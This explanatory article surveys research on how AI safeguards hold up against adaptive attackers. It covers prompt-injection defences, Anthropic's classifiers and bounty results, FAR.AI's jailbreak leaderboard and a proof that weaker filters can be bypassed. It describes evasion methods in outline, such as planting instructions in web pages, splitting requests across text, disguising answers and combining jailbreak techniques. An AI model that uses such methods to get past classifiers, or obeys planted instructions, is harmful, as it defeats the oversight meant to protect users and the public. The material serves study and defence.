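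## AI defences tested by attackers who know how they work

Pay-TV companies tried to keep their card designs secret, but outsiders learned about them from leaks or by taking cards apart. Researchers who invent defences for AI models usually publish them, so an attacker can read how they work.

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these defences with fixed collections of attacks that had worked on earlier models. A good result shows that the defence stops those attacks, but someone who has read the paper describing the defence will try others. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker keeps changing the attack to get past the defence.

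Many of these evaluations concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that can act for their users through tools such as email or a calendar. A third party plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The victim is the user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker.

### Twelve published defences

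In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The defences took four approaches:

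- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from outside.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers.
- Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

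Nasr and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs and assumed that the attacker knew the design. They put no artificial limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Some of their attacks needed access to the model's weights, while others needed only its replies. One automated attacker was a language model that was given the methods section of each defence's paper and improved through repeated attempts.

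Another automated attacker searched for prompt injections in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and travel tasks. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for seven defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts before success | Tasks completed |
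|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also did best against the adaptive attack, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

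The other five defences did no better. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, for which the previously reported rate was 2%. Data Sentinel failed in every case.

The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the added defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a lower rate than on Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard. Spotlighting cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%, though it made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues thought a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

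### How much the attacker gained from knowing the design

The tests of MELON most directly measure how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it succeeded in 95%. That knowledge therefore let the attacker succeed in about four-fifths of the scenarios where it had previously failed, but it had already succeeded in most scenarios without it.

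The team also held a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers did not tell entrants which defences they faced, or whether they faced any. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

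Most submissions to the contest failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. MELON would look strong if judged only by the share of attempts it blocked, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Secrecy did little to protect these defences because attackers could learn what they needed from the responses. VideoCrypt's signature check had prevented this, but an AI model has to accept messages that its customers write.

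### Stronger models and stronger attackers in 2026

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a June 2026 study of seven defences by He, Wang and colleagues. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each defence. On a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had picked as vulnerable.

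The same team proposed a new defence, RETA, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. That request stays the same however many times an attacker rewords a planted instruction. None of six types of adaptive attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against RETA. The result is promising, but RETA's designers ran the attacks themselves, and several of the twelve defences from 2025 had looked equally good in their designers' own tests.

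Large developers' models also improved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest to attack 13 models, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies. Contestants found ways past the leading models of the time. By autumn, attacks from that contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

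Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger automated attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts between them in each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the target perform a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, held out for 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and for all 320 in 66%. Three leading open-weight models held out in only 1%.

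The attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, those models had almost no success against Argon within 150 attempts. A developer who tested Argon only with those attackers could have concluded that it was nearly immune.

The attacker also did better when it could read the target's private reasoning, which developers often hide. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when the attacker could read it. As with MELON, secrecy reduced successful attacks somewhat but did not stop them all.

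### Checks in ordinary program code

Some defences do not rely on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a password, in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker could send messages and read the replies, and had ten attempts in each round. The team tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence.

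Five of the set-ups relied at least partly on a language model to recognise or resist attacks. After 250 attempts, all five had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. Each eventually had a near-complete leak, the first (a filter on incoming messages) after about 390 attempts and the last after about 2,770.

A simple check on outgoing messages did better. Ordinary program code compared each reply with the text of the system prompt and blocked any reply that contained part of it. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two set-ups that used the check.)

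The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring program looked only for exact text from the prompt, which the check already blocked. A reworded or disguised secret could have passed both undetected, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment does show that an attacker cannot get past a fixed rule by persuasion.

The secrets also stayed hidden when the team removed the check from a set-up that combined all the defences. In 5,000 attempts, 23 replies leaked something, but the worst scored 0.1 and a single secret would have scored 0.3, so the leaks must have been fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name. Several imperfect layers together protected the secrets much longer than any one of them had alone, although the team ran this test only once.

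Protecting a password is also much easier to define than preventing harmful help. The developer knows the password in advance, so a program can search for it. Dangerous answers can't all be listed, because the same facts about a bacterium might help a student with homework or someone making a weapon, and a model can express them in countless ways. Developers therefore use classifiers that assess meaning, and an attacker can look for text that the classifiers get wrong.

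Program code can also control an agent's actions. A defence called Progent checks each action against a set of permissions before the agent carries it out. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote knowing how Progent works succeeded 2.6% of the time.

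The informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one, which suggests that the attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they tested only one small model and one kind of informed attack. Their company also builds security tools on this approach. With the protection in place, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

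Narisetty and colleagues compare this approach with how programmers dealt with a common attack on databases, in which an attacker typed commands into a form meant for data. Programmers solved it by separating commands from data rather than by getting better at spotting suspicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that marks the difference, so a model may treat anything it reads as an instruction. Permissions can limit what the agent does afterwards, but they cannot stop it from writing a dangerous answer.

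Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. They expected their attacks to fail in most of their scenarios because planted text could not change the plan. However, such designs suit a limited range of tasks. An agent cannot plan everything in advance if its user asks it to read an email and follow the instructions in it.

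### The argument that safety training is an arms race

Most refusal training does not separate instructions from data in this way. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that such training repeats a familiar pattern in computer security, where attackers find a weakness, defenders patch it, and attackers find another.

Williams-King and colleagues draw their main comparison with memory errors, bugs that let an attacker's input overwrite parts of a computer's memory that a program needs to run. After decades of patches and protective measures, such errors still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. The lasting remedy has been to use programming languages that prevent them, or to prove mathematically that a program has none. Williams-King and colleagues see the same underlying fault in language models, which receive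 the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single stream.

They give two further reasons why patching favours the attacker:

- New jailbreaks are cheap. Bloggers with few resources maintain lists of them, while a defence takes substantial work and often fails against other kinds of attack. One short phrase went on defeating system prompts on OpenAI's models for 22 months.
- Developers add refusal training after a model has already learned most of what it knows. The training examples can cover only a fraction of the requests the model is able to answer.

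Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt "more principled" defences. They suggest strictly separating the developer's instructions from the user's text, as programmers did with databases. They also point to research on systems that supply a mathematical proof, checkable by a simple program, that a proposed action is safe. Where proof is impossible, a system might estimate an upper limit on the chance of harm and act only if that limit is low enough.

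These methods can be expensive. According to Williams-King and colleagues, NASA spent about $30 million a year to keep errors in a 400,000-line program to 0.01 per thousand lines. That is about four errors in total, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual rate. NASA also knew precisely what the program should do. A proof that an AI's answer is safe would need an equally precise definition of harm, and Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that ideas such as human intentions are hard to formalise.

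Later tests support part of the prediction by Williams-King and colleagues, in that attackers still succeed, but they have to work harder. In 2025 the search by Nasr and colleagues defeated an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 attempts. A year later, a more capable attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in two-thirds of scenarios after 320 attempts. The comparison is rough because the tests used different tasks, and both concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. But Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the filters around Gemini 4 Argon, so the improvement was in the model itself. Williams-King and colleagues may have underestimated how much harder developers could make attacks without the redesign they call for.

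### Why a weaker filter can miss something

Developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it guards, since otherwise it would add greatly to the cost of each answer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues used cryptography to prove that this difference can let some attacks past any such filter.

Their main theorem, in simplified form, is that for any source G that produces a wide variety of innocent prompts, there is a second source, G′, that is about as quick to run, and a model, M′, that gives harmful answers to prompts from G′. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell G′'s prompts from G's.

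The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The filter has much less computing time than the model.
2. The filter cannot examine the model's internal workings while it is in use, although its designers may have tested the model's answers beforehand.
3. The filter must let most innocent prompts through. (A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack.)
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve. One version uses

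s = r^(2^t) mod n

where n, as in VideoCrypt's Fiat-Shamir test, is the product of two secret primes. To find s, a solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Cryptographers believe that nobody can shorten this work without knowing the primes, even by using many computers at once. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes, p and q, and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1).

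For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to start with 2 and square it ten times, modulo 77, which gives 16. The setter divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and can require billions of squarings.

The proof uses a model with enough time to solve such a puzzle and follow an instruction locked inside it. The filter runs out of time before it can detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

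Ball and colleagues proved that at least one model defeats every fast filter. They did not prove this of every model, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* overstates the result. The researchers built their model for the proof and accept that its behaviour is contrived, but say cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a flaw once considered theoretical that let thieves take more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016.

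There is some evidence of a similar gap in practice. Quanta Magazine also reports that in October 2025 a team led by Jaiden Fairoze exploited the difference in power between filters and models to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The theorem inspired the team's attack, which did not need advanced cryptography.

The theorem does not establish how hard it would be to find a gap in an ordinary model, how many attempts an attacker would need or how often anyone would succeed. Those questions matter a great deal. No key could have fixed VideoCrypt's weakness to image processing, yet Sky lost little to it while the attack was expensive. The theorem also does not rule out defence by filters that are as powerful as the model or that read its internal activity, as some of OpenAI's do.

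Ball and colleagues proved a separate result about filters on a model's answers, which applies even to filters with more computing time than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. They note that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it was for the passwords that Deep and colleagues protected.

Ball and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Bengio and others to use a trustworthy AI as a guard for a less trustworthy one. A weaker guard would face the limits in the theorem, and they ask why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the guard were equally capable. One possible reply is that the guard might be good at judging answers but slow or poor at producing them, although their result about answers shows that judging can be hard too.

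### Research prototypes and products in use

Developers can fairly object that researchers usually test a defence under conditions that favour the attacker. Most of the twelve defences in the 2025 study were research prototypes, and Nasr and colleagues mainly tested them one at a time. Their attackers could make hundreds of attempts without being banned. A company that runs a hosted model can combine several defences, watch for repeated attempts and change the defences after an attack.

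The objection applies less well to Model Armor, a product Google already sold, which failed in 90% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues also report that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. They still call detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to add and stop some less skilled attackers.

In a smaller test by Kurakin and colleagues, with a product's outside defences switched on, the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. In their main test, with those defences off, a stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. The main test also used different tasks and many more attempts, so the outside defences cannot account for the whole difference.

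An imperfect defence can still stop most people who make only a few attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attacks would have succeeded within a hundred attempts. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, and more than a third withstood all hundred attempts.

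The value of such a defence depends on whether the attacker can repeat the attack without being detected. Someone who tries a hundred jailbreaks from one account gives the provider a hundred chances to detect them. Prompt injection is harder to catch this way, because an attacker may be able to practise on a separate copy of the agent and send the victim only the version that worked.

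## Safeguards on hosted frontier models, 2025 and 2026

Unlike most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard a commercial product. The company has published how they work, what they cost to run and how often testers got past them, but it keeps the classifiers on its own servers. An attacker can therefore study the design but has no copy to practise on.

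### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic turns the list into training examples in four steps.

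1. A language model without refusal training writes harmful and harmless requests for the categories on the list, and answers them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some of them into the form of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers see the same content in many guises.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. Anthropic adds a large stock of ordinary harmless text and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

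If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

One classifier reads the user's whole request before the model answers, and a second reads only the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. An answer written in a secret code might get past the second classifier, so Anthropic trained the first to block requests that try to set up such a code.

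### A bounty for people who knew the design

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions their jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, so they started with roughly the knowledge Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy would have.

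An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, though it could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, and nine contained more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report contained more than five.

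However, the prototype was far too strict to sell. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website, and a filter that blocks nearly half of all requests will also stop many attacks.

One tester seemed to have succeeded completely, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content. VideoCrypt's decoders had a similar fault. They tested each card's identity but did not reject the cards that failed.

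Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the marking scheme. Testers reworded a question until it looked harmless, or obtained very long answers that earned marks by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful than you would expect from their scores.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that a partial jailbreak is of little use to someone who needs help with a long process. Their best tester combined several jailbreaks and got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needed full answers at ten steps and had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and the researchers offer their model only as an illustration.

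### A practical version, tested less severely

Anthropic then built a less strict version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

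The automated test used a fixed set of attempts. Some used techniques absent from the training examples, and some were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody adjusted them in response to this version's replies. So in early 2025 Anthropic had an impractical prototype that had held up against thousands of hours of human attack, and a practical version that it had tested only with automated attacks.

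### The 2026 redesign

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, described the older design's weaknesses. Attackers had exploited the separation between its two classifiers. Some split a request into pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

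Such attacks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this gap because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They reduced the cost by having a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity:

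p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is a long list of numbers that the model has already computed while writing a token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight (W), then adds up the results and a constant (b). The function σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, Anthropic averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

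The probe needs very little computation because it reads internal activity that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, on one of Google's open models, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe reads this internal activity, the theorem by Ball and colleagues does not cover it.

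In the finished system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
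|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first design were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions. The people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the last two designs, but experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

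Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. At the first design's rate, they would have found three or four in as many attempts, so luck may explain part of the improvement. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties over the course of testing.

The saving in cost is much clearer. If the first design still adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, as it did in 2025, the final one adds less than 1%. Anthropic also contrasts the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that drop did not come from the new design, since the older type of classifier had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the same comparison.

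### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute also measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to break them. Davies (2025), who works there, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. But the safeguards on every leading model the Institute had tested could still be broken.

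Developers had concentrated on the worst dangers. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies therefore credits the improvement to engineering work rather than greater capability.

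Seven hours is still only a working day for a specialist. The figure is not directly comparable with the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme, because the testers, questions and definitions of success differed.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, found critical weaknesses in the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It then worked with both companies to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). In July 2026 it published a comparison of four companies' leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

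They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A jailbreak usually combines several techniques, for example a fictional setting with a false claim of authority. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

The team tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote many of the requests, and outside specialists reviewed the more technical half. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed down the combinations in three stages.

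1. They tried each combination on eight requests in each area. It went forward in an area if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in that area, and again required success on half.
3. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

Three automated checks tested whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. People who judged 600 of the answers agreed with the automated verdict 89% of the time. The checks counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

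| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert had not tailored them to either model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had also resisted every attack. The number of universal jailbreaks the expert found for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other areas stayed about the same or rose.

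FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says an attacker with $24 could find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on the model in every area. The full report does not support the second claim. It gives $58 as the cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and even the expert found none for biology.

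The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They measure how much harder one model is to break than another, not market prices. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit that depends partly on how many combinations the team tried. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

A more important limit is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Such attacks had defeated most of the twelve research defences, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-protected models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weaker evidence than the high counts for Grok and Gemini, whose safeguards failed even without these attacks.

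Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had found that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Even so, the result seems to have surprised experts. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI head Adam Gleave, describes him as having doubted until recently that developers could build effective defences against people determined to cause harm.

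### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI published a minimum standard with the results. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, from reliably producing usable help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

- monitoring the model's private reasoning
- monitoring its internal activity
- filtering requests and answers independently
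- training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing jailbreaks in combination as well as one at a time.

Other developers already use these defences and have described them publicly, so FAR.AI argues that a company has little excuse for failing the standard. It does not treat a pass as proof of security, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm.

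The case for a common standard is that a terrorist whom one model turns away can try another, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little good if Grok 4.5 will answer the same question. This argument is reasonable where the weaker model knows enough to help, but it has less force for abilities that only the best-protected models have.

The two companies with the strongest safeguards had more than a year to find and fix weaknesses before FAR.AI's test. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. Publishing the general design did not prevent either company from improving its safeguards.

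More recent tests have used other methods. Gray Swan, a security company, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In late 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates understate the danger from someone who keeps trying. They also can't be compared with FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro to see how much Google has improved, because FAR.AI measured something different.

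A model can also score well on such tests by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreaks.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than nearly all human experts. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added the strongest safeguards it had yet applied to a model.

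Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoyed users, but it meant a small failure would usually let through only something harmless. Before the launch, Anthropic, outside organisations and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

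On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

It is not clear that a jailbreak was the government's reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic's stated "understanding" was that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one.

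By 30 June Anthropic had reported that the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This makes the bypass a likely reason for the order, but the account comes from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives only national security as the government's reason.

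The government may also have had wider concerns. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company argued that if everyone had to withdraw products over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get.

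Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

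The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described, Anthropic was to find and fix security risks on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use it found (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

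Anthropic's own list is more detailed. It undertook to:

- give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share the new safeguards it builds in response
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work with the government, so not all of it was a concession. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about foreign users.

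FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned, so the model's perfect result probably reflects the stricter safeguards and may not apply to the version Anthropic launched in June.

### Reporting jailbreaks and watching accounts

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much one jailbreak matters. Anthropic proposed judging a jailbreak by four things: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

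Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such channels are still inadequate across the industry. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

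Account monitoring is meant to catch jailbreaks that nobody reports. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and admits that this policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. Its bounty hunters, who had permission to keep trying, made 198,000 attempts on the final 2026 design to find one serious jailbreak. Anyone without that permission would risk losing their account long before making that many attempts, though someone with many accounts could spread the attempts among them.

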